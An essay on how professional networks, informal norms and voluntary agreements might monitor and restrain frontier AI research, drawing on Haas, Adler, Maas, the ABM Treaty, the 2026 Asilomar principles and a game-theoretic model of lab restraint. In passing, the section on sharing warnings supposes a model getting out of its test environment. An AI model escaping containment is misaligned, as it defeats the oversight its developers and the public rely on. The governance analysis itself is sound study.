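# Professional networks and informal norms for monitoring and restraining frontier AI research

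## What professional networks are and how they can slow research

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with two rivals, Anthropic and Google, on a body to set standards for AI safety. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

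No law requires the three companies to do this. Scientists, engineers and firms in several fields have tried to use similar voluntary arrangements to watch research they consider dangerous, and at times to slow it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them, is a recent case. A professional network consists of people or organisations who share expertise, exchange information and set expectations for one another without legal authority. Informal norms largely hold it together. These are shared expectations about conduct, such as the habit among AI safety researchers of posting ideas on public forums, and they are upheld by reputation and peer pressure rather than law. Self-regulation goes a step further, because an industry or profession sets rules and applies them to itself. The planned standards body would be an example.

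### Epistemic communities and other groups

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the study of expert networks much of its vocabulary. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have in common:

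- normative and principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes
- notions of validity, that is, criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge
- a policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at a set of problems in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

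Researchers who study how advanced AI could go badly wrong nearly fit this description. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described an epistemic community rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Members of the community relied heavily on trust and reputation. A fairly small group had outsized influence on policy, and the close ties created a risk that everyone would think alike.

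AI researchers as a whole fit the definition less well. Belfield (2020) did apply it to them in *Activism by the AI Community*, counting faculty, engineers, graduate students and campaigners as one community with strong shared causal beliefs. He also noted other scholars' doubts about the community's coherence on military AI. Haas would probably have called most of these people a profession. He gave the example of economists, who share a training and a body of knowledge, but among whom only a subgroup such as the Keynesians, who bring common values and beliefs to a concrete set of projects, can make up an epistemic community. By 2026 people in AI clearly held different causal beliefs. On 14 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told a conference that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". The same day Bilal Chughtai, a former DeepMind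 researcher, wrote that AI has the potential to kill everyone.

Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to new evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would stay because its stake would not have changed. His example was whaling, where scientists who studied whales argued alongside whaling industry managers and an environmentalist lobby. According to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a White House plan for a public-private AI regulator stalled after Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, publicly opposed it. Nvidia and Meta are a likely interest group because they have a commercial stake in such a decision whatever researchers find out about the risks, even if Huang also argues from the science.

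A trade association is an interest group of firms with a formal membership. Leading AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes good practice for outside safety assessments. Members also use the Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026).

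Joining a social movement requires neither expertise nor a commercial stake. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and seeks an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets on their own. Many AI researchers belong to it, and Belfield counts some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories of a 2015 open letter on these weapons. But supporters only need to want the ban, and they can disagree about how such weapons would fail or have no opinion on it.

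A community of practice, finally, is a group of people who learn and maintain a common way of doing something, whether or not they agree on theory. The people who test AI models are one example. In July 2026 a network of government institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), completed its first guidance for testers. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance covers how to define the aim of a test and choose benchmarks, how to make results comparable by attending to model settings and scoring, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and which logs to keep. Testers can follow it even if they disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

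One person may belong to several of these groups. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most research on epistemic communities had focused narrowly on groups of scientists. This matters for frontier AI, where company executives, security engineers and auditors also take part. "Professional network" is therefore the wider term, and "epistemic community" applies only where the four shared elements are present.

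### Monitoring, restraint and the means of each

Monitoring is finding out what AI developers are building, what it can do and what has gone wrong. Restraint is delaying or not doing research that one could carry out, or not publishing or releasing it. A network may monitor well without restraining research at all. The testers' guidance improves measurement, but the subjects AISI lists don't include a rule for holding back a model after a bad result. AISI presents outside testing as a way to promote "trusted adoption" of AI, so better monitoring may even bring models into use sooner. Without monitoring, competitors can't tell whether a company that announces it is slowing down has done so.

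People without legal power influence research by making it expensive to disregard them. Belfield takes from labour economics a definition of bargaining power that fits here: a party is strong if a breakdown in talks would hurt its opponent and it could itself escape or bear the damage. The main means are these:

- Withholding results. Anyone who wants the finding must do the work again, which takes time and money, though the effect ends once somebody rediscovers it. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about model tests in general but for holding back sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards and techniques for breaking a model's safeguards.
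- Refusing work. An employer that cannot replace the people who refuse must change the project or go without them. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew it.
- Agreeing a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined kind of research. Once the leading groups have joined, a defector loses standing with colleagues, and the definition makes the breach easy to point to. General sympathy for caution lacks that force. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced support, but support for a slower pace does not say which experiment has to stop.
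- Setting conditions for publication, collaboration or membership. Exclusion can cost a researcher a career and a company its credibility. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott every part of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons.
- Sharing warnings. A company that has heard from a rival how a model got out of its test environment, and does nothing, cannot plead ignorance when its own model does the same. The planned standards body is to write rules for reporting such incidents.
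- Testing others' models. An independent result gives customers, investors and officials something to hold against the developer's own account. The developer can usually refuse access, but then has to explain the refusal.
- Reporting misconduct. Employees know things that outsiders cannot find out, and disclosure can bring lawsuits, official inquiries and a loss of public trust.
- Informing governments. Officials can bind everyone, including companies that ignore their peers. Haas expected decision makers to turn to experts when they were uncertain, and often only after a crisis. He added that some consult experts merely to justify a policy they already want, or to spread the blame if it fails.

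Governments do sometimes respond. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies issued a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A US congressman then backed them in a press release and asked for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*), though one congressman's support is still far from a law.

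Several of these methods work only while the people who use them are hard to replace. Hassabis said in 2019 that researchers could "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand. In October 2026, Fried and Mills reported in *AI's rebellion phase* that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other leading companies. They concluded that any deal the companies strike with the US government or with one another would also have to satisfy the companies' top scientists.

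Belfield listed reasons why workers' leverage might shrink. The supply of trained people was growing, few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept some from speaking even after they had left. A larger workforce that no longer met at the same few conferences might also be less willing to act together. However, in a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This is some evidence that AI workers are willing to leave, but not that any company changed course as a result.

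Two events in the autumn of 2026 show how much the result of speaking out can vary. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, this resignation differed from earlier ones because key staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that they also said the dismissals could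 discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. If they are right, the dismissals deprived remaining staff and outside evaluators of a source of information.

### Who takes part in frontier AI

Researchers and other employees do the work and can refuse it. Companies decide what to train and release, and control most of the information about it. Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models or review developers' safety claims. Standards bodies turn working habits into written specifications. Scientific panels, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, summarise the evidence for governments.

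*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assigns governments the task of refining institutional rules, while international organisations coordinate standards, industry builds safety into development, and academia provides methods and evidence. The countries it assessed had made the most progress on institutions and organisation. They were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability, which all require specialist skills that many governments have to find outside their own staff.

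Government-run institutes are hybrids because they belong to the state but take part in professional networks much as a university laboratory would. Their scientists use the same methods and attend the same conferences as evaluators elsewhere, and they write guidance that nobody has to follow. But ministers fund the institutes and can change their purpose. NAAIMES, whose members come from nine countries and the European Union, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name, according to NAAIMES (2026), because it decided to refocus on the science of evaluation. Intergovernmental bodies are also hybrids. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, for instance, experts supply much of the substance, but states hold the seats and decide whether there will be a treaty.

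The line between informal norms and law is no clearer when officials and companies negotiate directly. In December 2026 a White House task force agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on dates by which each company would hire an outside safety auditor and set up an internal team to monitor its models. The government convened the meeting and published the commitments, but they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Such government involvement adds political pressure to follow an informal norm without making it law.

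### Three positions and four questions

Some scholars and practitioners hold that shared practice can come before formal institutions and prepare for them. For example, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that an American expert community developed ideas about nuclear arms control that governments later adopted. Sceptics reply that restraint fails without enforcement, because a company that holds back loses ground to one that does not. Others object to the experts' authority, however effective the experts may be. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

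Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it turns on four questions of fact:

- Can anyone outside an AI company see what it is doing?
- Does voluntary restraint hold when companies compete?
- Does informal practice turn into binding rules?
- Can it reach across national rivalries, above all the one between the United States and China?

Favourable answers would be strong evidence against the view that nothing works without enforcement. They would not settle the objection about authority. That objection could become more pressing if the answer to the question about binding rules is yes, because rules that private experts drafted would then apply to people who had no say in them.

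## The case that shared practice can come before institutions

People who want to begin with shared practice argue that AI developers, scientists and officials can start to work more safely now, and that the habits they form will supply much of the content of later rules. They may still see a use for treaties and regulators. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, has developed the fullest theory behind this view. The view rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

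### The premises

The first claim is that formal global governance will arrive too late. Recent diplomacy gives little reason to doubt it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A conference to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty then failed to agree on a final document, and negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft.

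Governments have done little better when they discussed AI directly. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that at a United Nations summit in 2024 there was neither support nor money for an ambitious new global body. He argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, since the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. Governments are usually slow to act, but he notes an exception in the Montreal Protocol, under which they moved quickly to protect the ozone layer.

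The case also depends on experts being able to agree on what counts as competent conduct before states agree on rules. This is plausible because testers who agree on which logs to keep give up almost nothing, whereas a government that signs a treaty gives up some freedom of action and has to consider what its rivals will do with theirs. The government institutes in NAAIMES agreed on testing practices of this kind in 2026. Agreement gets harder when the conduct requires people to give up more. Testers may share a method for measuring whether a model can help to design a pathogen and still disagree about whether a bad result should stop its release. The assumption is therefore more plausible for monitoring than for restraint.

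A third assumption is that people copy and keep the practices that work. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that several leading laboratories recently added restrictions to their systems, without waiting for an international agreement, when they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. But Herzog and colleagues add that the industry has often stopped short of restricting commercially valuable models. A practice may spread because it prevents harm, or because it is cheap and reassures customers, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which.

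Finally, institutions must codify what practitioners already do. Officials who lack technical knowledge may find it easier to write down a working routine than to invent one, and companies that already follow the routine have less reason to object. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that today's frameworks become the baselines against which future proposals must be justified. If so, early practice has a lasting influence whether it is good or bad, and a weak routine that every company follows could make a stricter law harder to pass.

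Chesterman objects that if AI moves too fast for treaties, it may also move too fast for norms to develop and spread. The best reply is that a practice gives some protection as soon as one laboratory adopts it, while a treaty gives none until it takes effect.

### Adler's mechanism

Adler's theory is evolutionary, although he does not borrow it from biology. In 1992 he wrote mainly about ideas. By the time of his 2019 book he had moved to practices, meaning patterned actions that have a meaning for the people who perform them, together with the skills and expectations that those people need. Adler, in *World Ordering*, holds that some practices survive in preference to others and that communities of practice carry them. Putting the earlier and later versions together gives four steps:

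1. New ideas arise. People act on expectations, and when events disappoint them they look for another way to act. Suppose that a laboratory's tests miss a dangerous ability, which users discover a week after release. The staff now have a reason to try a different test.
2. People with political power select some of these ideas. In the example, a chief executive or a minister makes the new test a condition of release.
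3. Organisations retain the selected ideas in routines. The test acquires a budget and a place in the training of new staff, who follow it without having taken part in the original argument.
4. The ideas spread abroad. Researchers publish the method and officials describe it to their foreign counterparts, who may adopt it for reasons of their own.

Merit is only one influence on which practices survive. According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, Adler also gives weight to practitioners' material and social resources, their authority to set rights and duties, their ability to convince an audience and form coalitions, and chance. In his theory, people can learn to run a stronger autocracy as well as to promote human rights, so "learning" does not imply moral improvement. Adler adds a separate standard, which he calls common humanity values, under which less domination,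 poverty and violence count as progress.

The mechanism can therefore spread racing as easily as restraint. Laboratories could copy from one another the habit of releasing early or of testing for longer.

### The arms controllers and the 1972 treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. They left their own cities exposed because such defences could make it more tempting to strike first. The defences could never stop a full attack, but a country that attacked without warning might destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground, and its defences might then stop the weak, disorganised reply. Without them, neither side could hope to escape retaliation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Failure of the ABM Treaty* (2001) opposes the treaty but accepts that,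 in theory at least, it makes sense to limit such defences for this reason.

American specialists developed this line of thought. Adler's explanation of their influence starts from the fact that the superpowers had never fought a nuclear war. Leaders therefore had no experience to draw on, and the experts' causal theories and models shaped leaders' expectations. The American government then chose the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviets.

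According to reading notes posted online as *Adler* (2008), which quote Adler's article, the experts helped to think through bargaining positions, formulate rules and find means of verification, among other things. They also suggested reviews after the treaty and conditions for withdrawing from it. Many became "full partners" of politicians, administrators and military officers in making policy. The ideas lasted partly because the people who held them had jobs in government and procedures to run.

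The experts also passed their ideas to the Soviet Union. Von Hippel (1989) recounts in *Arms Control Physics* that American and Soviet scientists had talked quietly about missile defence since the first Pugwash conference in 1957. In 1964 the Americans argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary and would set off a race between offence and defence, and they proposed a treaty to limit such systems. The two governments signed one in 1972.

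Adler found that the American experts were split into several factions, which shared common ground against intellectual and political rivals. This is encouraging for AI, where researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, because it suggests that they need only agree on enough to support a particular measure. The finding also loosens Haas's definition, which requires members of an epistemic community to share causal beliefs.

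The sequence of events fits Adler's account, but it also fits others. Structural realists, who explain states' behaviour by the distribution of power among them, could say that each superpower was by then strong enough to overwhelm the other's defences, so both gained by not paying for them. On this view, the experts put into words a bargain that the balance of forces had already made attractive.

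*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers a less sweeping alternative. People have variously wanted arms control to bring disarmament, stability, or an advantage over the other side. Those who created and supported the ABM Treaty advanced all three aims, so a politician could vote for it without believing the experts' theory.

Soviet conduct is harder to interpret. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the Soviets went on to build large numbers of "counterforce" weapons, which are meant to destroy enemy missiles. A government that had fully accepted the American theory of stability would have had less use for them. But the Institute blames the treaty, which allowed each side to protect only one missile field and so left the other missiles as tempting targets. Soviet planners may have accepted the argument about defending cities and still built weapons to attack the unprotected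 missiles.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* is a case study of the scientists' talks. Its author later told a reader that the talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators willing to propose extensive limits and enthusiastic about reaching a deal. But the author did not think the talks were necessary for the treaty, since ordinary bargaining might have produced a similar result.

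The firmest conclusion is that experts supplied the treaty's content, having worked out what to limit, why, and how to check compliance before the governments negotiated. Whether the governments would have reached some agreement anyway remains open. The history is therefore much stronger evidence that shared expertise can prepare the way for an institution than that it will produce one. The treaty also did not last. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw because, in his view, the treaty had outlived its purpose (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

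One success is also weak evidence of how often experts succeed. Kalish's *Existential Risk* examines a less successful case, the AI safety community in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. The community had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community but had no lasting influence on policy in either country. Kalish attributes this mainly to great-power competition. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation and pressure for deregulation followed. In Adler's terms, the ideas existed and had begun to spread, but governments did not keep selecting them. Kalish's cases end before six companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in 2026, so the failure may not be final.

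AI also differs from missile defence in that private laboratories build frontier models, whereas two governments owned the missiles and could decide for themselves to stop. Shaw and colleagues warn that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes rather than through objects that anyone can count or ban. They cite the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is deeply embedded in both sectors.

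### Embedded globalism

Adler turned to AI in two later essays. Adler (2020), in *Control power as a special case of protean power*, used AI to illustrate radical uncertainty. The political scientists Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert use "protean power" to mean the influence people gain by improvising when they cannot calculate what will happen. Adler argued that whether protean power endangers or protects humanity depends less on calculating risks than on whether people act on common humanity values. A laboratory that accepted this argument would not wait for a reliable estimate of the danger before changing how it worked.

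In *Conclusion* (2021), Adler wrote that neither climate change nor AI can wait for dependable global governance, and asked what could be done without it. In his view, people must first understand that a global danger results from simultaneous harmful practices at local, national and international levels. They must then cooperate out of necessity, which requires embedding global problems and their solutions in national interests. He called the result "embedded globalism".

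On this view, a government will do more about a global danger once it sees the danger as its own. An official indifferent to the fate of humanity may still care a great deal about the country's banks and power stations. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. By the middle of the year, Chesterman, who thinks the main gap in AI governance is the lack of red lines for uncontrollable systems, saw signs that worries about cybersecurity were changing the political calculation, roughly as Adler would predict.

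Adler described communities of practice that learn, experiment and negotiate with one another, with power spread among states, companies, scientists and public opinion. Democratic practices would have to sustain common humanity values while promoting national interests.

National interest is also the main reason for racing, which weakens this approach. Embedding works best where the country that builds a dangerous system would itself suffer from an accident or a theft, and much less well where a government expects to gain the advantage and leave others with the harm.

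### Maas and the small group

Matthijs Maas, of the Institute for Law & AI in Boston, has applied the nuclear precedent to AI more directly. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he argued that building norms into institutions can slow the spread of weapons, and that organised epistemic communities can catalyse arms control. His 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, develops the argument. In his account, experts reframe a new technology as something that needs a common norm, the norm gains acceptance, and states later use it as a basis for cooperation and institutions.

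Chesterman notes that this account depends on smaller, informal and like-minded groups being able to settle the norms, even if this fragments global governance further. It is understandable that Maas would accept that fragmentation, since ten people who already share most of their assumptions can agree on a rule in a week, while a conference of every state may never do so. But the group is fast because it leaves out the people most likely to object, and they may later reject the rule. On durability, the Bennett School argues that when institutions facing similar problems independently arrive at similar priorities, the result is hard to dismiss as a Western imposition. A norm that one group exports is easier to dismiss in this way.

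The history of military AI gives some support to Maas's sequence. According to Chesterman, specialists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in about 2009, drawing on a growing academic literature, and mainstream campaign groups later took up the cause. In 2013 a UN Special Rapporteur called for a moratorium, which helped put the subject on the agenda. A small group can evidently help start diplomatic discussion, but that is still far from securing a treaty.

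In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas argues that a regime can count as governance, and be effective, without being a centralised, worldwide and formal agreement. He adds that the limits of what is politically possible have often moved suddenly and could do so again. This makes preparation worthwhile even when governments show no interest, because a group with a worked-out proposal can put it forward if those limits move.

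*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) identifies two gaps in Maas's account. Maas gives experts the task of translating between technical knowledge and regulation, but does not explore in detail who would fund or oversee this work. He also says less about why those who benefit from secrecy or speed would voluntarily restrain themselves. The first gap matters a good deal in AI because AI companies employ many of the experts.

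### The 2026 Asilomar process

The most deliberate recent attempt to apply the theory began on 8 April 2026, when more than 100 people met for two days at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies [CNS], 2026) lists participants from frontier laboratories, American national laboratories, several foreign ministries and universities. The programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (CNS, 2026), named speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside former defence officials. One panel was to consider the potential for industry-led self-regulation.

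The organisers call their aim "anticipatory arms control", which means seeking restraint before a technology is militarised or becomes hard to restrict. Herzog and colleagues think this needs a standing forum because an AI company may be the first to notice a new capability, but it takes experts on weapons and conflict to judge whether that capability creates a concrete danger.

In June the organisers published seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, set out in full:

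- AI must protect human survival, and so must reinforce the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
- Humans must keep meaningful control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, with the ability to override an AI system even under severe time pressure.
- AI governance must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability, for example through confidence-building measures and better communication in a crisis.
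- AI developers must help to anticipate and govern the risks.
- Those who use AI for monitoring and verification must do so responsibly, keep humans accountable and guard sensitive information.
- Governance must include the whole world, and limits on access to dangerous capabilities should go together with efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting them.
- AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

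Laboratories have the most to do under the fourth principle. They should assess new capabilities before release, including whether they might change incentives or lower the practical barriers to acquiring or using weapons. As the risks grow, laboratories should support stronger oversight. Their legal, financial and institutional obligations should reflect the overriding priority of preventing extinction.

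The principle does not set a threshold at which a laboratory must hold a model back, or name anyone to judge the assessment. A company that already tests its models could endorse it without changing anything. As a norm of restraint, it lacks the clear definition that makes a moratorium effective by allowing colleagues to recognise a breach.

It is also unclear how many people support the text. The conference secretariat, not the participants, adopted it, based on the discussions. The programme listed principles as a topic for the first day's small groups "if time permits", and then gave them a slot in the closing session. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for a continuing process, but this endorsement commits them to more meetings, not to any of the seven points.

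The organisers acknowledge that many firms, investors and researchers do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. They also believe that a process dominated by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. They plan to hold a second conference in April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and they want shared standards and thresholds for AI in the nuclear and biological domains. An agreed list of capabilities that call for closer scrutiny would take the process past Adler's first step, because laboratories would have something specific to adopt or refuse.

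### Networks in place of a regulator

The Asilomar organisers want to strengthen the existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. Advocates of soft law (informal rules, norms and agreements that no court enforces) often have a different goal. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Thierer (2023) argues that control through a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He also thinks bans and pauses would be futile, because many countries would never give up a capability that their adversaries were still developing.

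Thierer would rely on constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies. He recommends learning from the way many separate organisations govern the internet, using agreements among small groups of countries, and enlisting the "epistemic community" of AI developers. His default is "permissionless innovation", the freedom to develop new systems without prior approval, though he accepts that a few uses, such as pervasive police facial recognition, may call for more caution. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also favours a distributed "network of networks" over a centralised system, arguing that no single government or body has the capacity to manage AI alone.

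The two versions recommend many of the same activities for now but differ over what should follow. If a government turned a voluntary test into a licence that every developer needed, most people who see practice as preparation would call it a success, while Thierer would probably call it a mistake. Adler fits partly with each side. His 1992 case ends in a treaty, but in 2021 he proposed his politics of learning instead of waiting for global governance, and he did not promise that formal institutions would come later.

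Thierer's argument against pauses also implies a limit on soft law. If countries will not give up a capability while their adversaries pursue it, a voluntary norm against pursuing it will fail too. He could answer that his networks are for spotting dangers and coordinating responses, which do not require anyone to fall behind. This is reasonable, but it makes his version mainly a case for monitoring, which is not enough for someone who thinks that certain research has to stop.

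### Guzzini's objection

In *The role of power in Emanuel Adler's evolutionary theory of World Ordering*, Stefano Guzzini, a theorist of international relations, makes a deeper criticism of how Adler treats power. He argues that Adler stresses what people can do with power and plays down the role of domination in keeping a social order together. In Guzzini's view, Adler's basic picture of the world allows for domination, but his political theory, which centres on communities, does not. Adler also explains why orders evolve largely by "epistemic practical authority", roughly the standing that lets some people settle what counts as competent practice. Guzzini argues that this authority cannot explain so much if evolution is as open to chance and context as Adler believes.

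The charge about domination is easy to illustrate with AI. Chesterman emphasises that a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Suppose the largest of them adopts a safety test, and smaller firms follow because their customers and insurers come to expect it. The test may have spread because of the company's size, though an observer might conclude that the industry had learned what works. It may also leave out the dangers that would be costly for that company to examine.

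Adler has a partial answer. His account of how ideas are selected includes resources and coalitions as well as merit. In his 2020 essay he wrote that power lies both in people's potential to dominate one another and in their acting together. The 1972 treaty also helps his case, because the experts could not force either superpower to act, so whatever influence they had must have come from persuasion and usefulness. Guzzini could reply that the American government chose which experts to hear, and that the Soviets listened because a superpower was making the offer.

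If wealth and position help determine which practices survive, survival is not good evidence that a practice makes anyone safer. People who rely on the theory would have to show separately that each practice improves safety, for instance by checking whether laboratories that use a test catch dangerous capabilities before release more often than laboratories that don't.

Adler has fewer ways to answer the causal charge. He can say, in keeping with his 2020 essay, that the world is indeterminate and that people acting together turn tendencies into reality, so his theory identifies possibilities rather than making predictions. This reply is consistent, and it fits the history of the ABM Treaty, which many things could have prevented. But it weakens the fourth premise, because if codification is only one possible outcome, the theory alone gives no reason to expect that the practices AI laboratories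 share today will be written into law.

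## The case that restraint needs enforcement

Many people who want AI research to slow down think laboratories will abandon informal norms once following them becomes a serious competitive disadvantage. A laboratory that adds a week of safety tests loses little to its rivals, but one that holds a model back for six months may lose customers, alarm investors and fall behind a less careful company. On this view, only states, or bodies they empower, can limit dangerous research.

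The heads of AI companies make part of this argument themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, could make AI's risks more acute. Anthropic had hoped to start a race to the top, in which companies would compete on safety, but Amodei had come to think the risks also called for a slower pace. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

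Financial markets add to the pressure. Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in September 2026 after company leaders called for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Martin thinks the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

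### A model of two companies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Two companies that faced this choice only once would both cheat. Rival laboratories face it repeatedly, so if one breaks an agreement to hold back, the other can respond by racing too. That threat may sustain an informal agreement without help from a state, and a small model shows when it does.

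In each period a company either holds back or races. If both hold back, each earns R. If both race, each earns P, which is less than R. A company that races in secret while its rival holds back earns T, which is more than R. In each period the rival has a probability q of discovering the breach. If it does, both companies race in every later period. A company values a payoff one period away at d times the same payoff today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient company.

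Suppose that the rival holds back. The company can compare the value of doing the same with the value of cheating:

1. Holding back for ever earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d).
2. Call the value of cheating V. The cheat earns T now. With probability q the rival finds out, and the cheat's future is then worth P/(1−d). With probability 1−q nobody notices, and the cheat starts the next period in the same position as before, which is worth V. So V = T + d[qP/(1−d) + (1−q)V].
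3. Collecting the terms in V gives V = [T + dqP/(1−d)] / [1−d(1−q)].
4. Holding back is stable if R/(1−d) is at least V. Multiplying both sides by (1−d) and by [1−d(1−q)] turns this into R(1−d+dq) ≥ (1−d)T + dqP.
5. Moving the terms with q to one side leaves **q ≥ (1−d)(T−R) / [d(R−P)]**.

The top of the fraction contains the extra profit from a period of cheating, T−R. The bottom contains what the company loses in each period after discovery, R−P. A more patient company gives that later loss more weight. The table shows three cases, all with R = 3 and P = 1.

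| Case | T | d | Detection probability needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient companies, modest prize | 5 | 0.9 | about 0.11 |
| Impatient companies, modest prize | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patient companies, very large prize | 21 | 0.9 | 1 |

Nobody has measured these payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, and only the comparison between the cases matters.

The patient companies need little monitoring. With a detection probability of 0.11 per period, a rival takes nine periods on average to notice a breach, yet the threat of a race still deters these companies. The impatient companies are deterred only if detection is certain. A company may be impatient because it is short of cash or worried about the next quarter's results, but also because it expects the contest to end soon. If it sees an even chance that there will be no next period, it should discount that period's profits by at least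 half.

A very large prize has the same effect on patient companies. With T = 21, a company that is certain to be caught cheating earns 21 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 30 in total, the same as holding back. If the prize is any larger, even certain detection won't deter cheating, because the company gains more before its rival can respond than it loses afterwards.

Research that might give a decisive lead, such as a system that can automate AI research, is of this kind. It also weakens the punishment. In the model, a company caught cheating falls back to the same P as everyone else, but a company that is far ahead may keep much of what it gained. If it goes on earning 2 instead of 1, the detection probability needed to deter it in the patient case doubles to 0.22. If it goes on earning 3 or more, no amount of detection will deter it. Informal restraint should therefore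 hold best for research with small, slow gains and worst for research that might give a decisive lead, the kind many people most want to stop.

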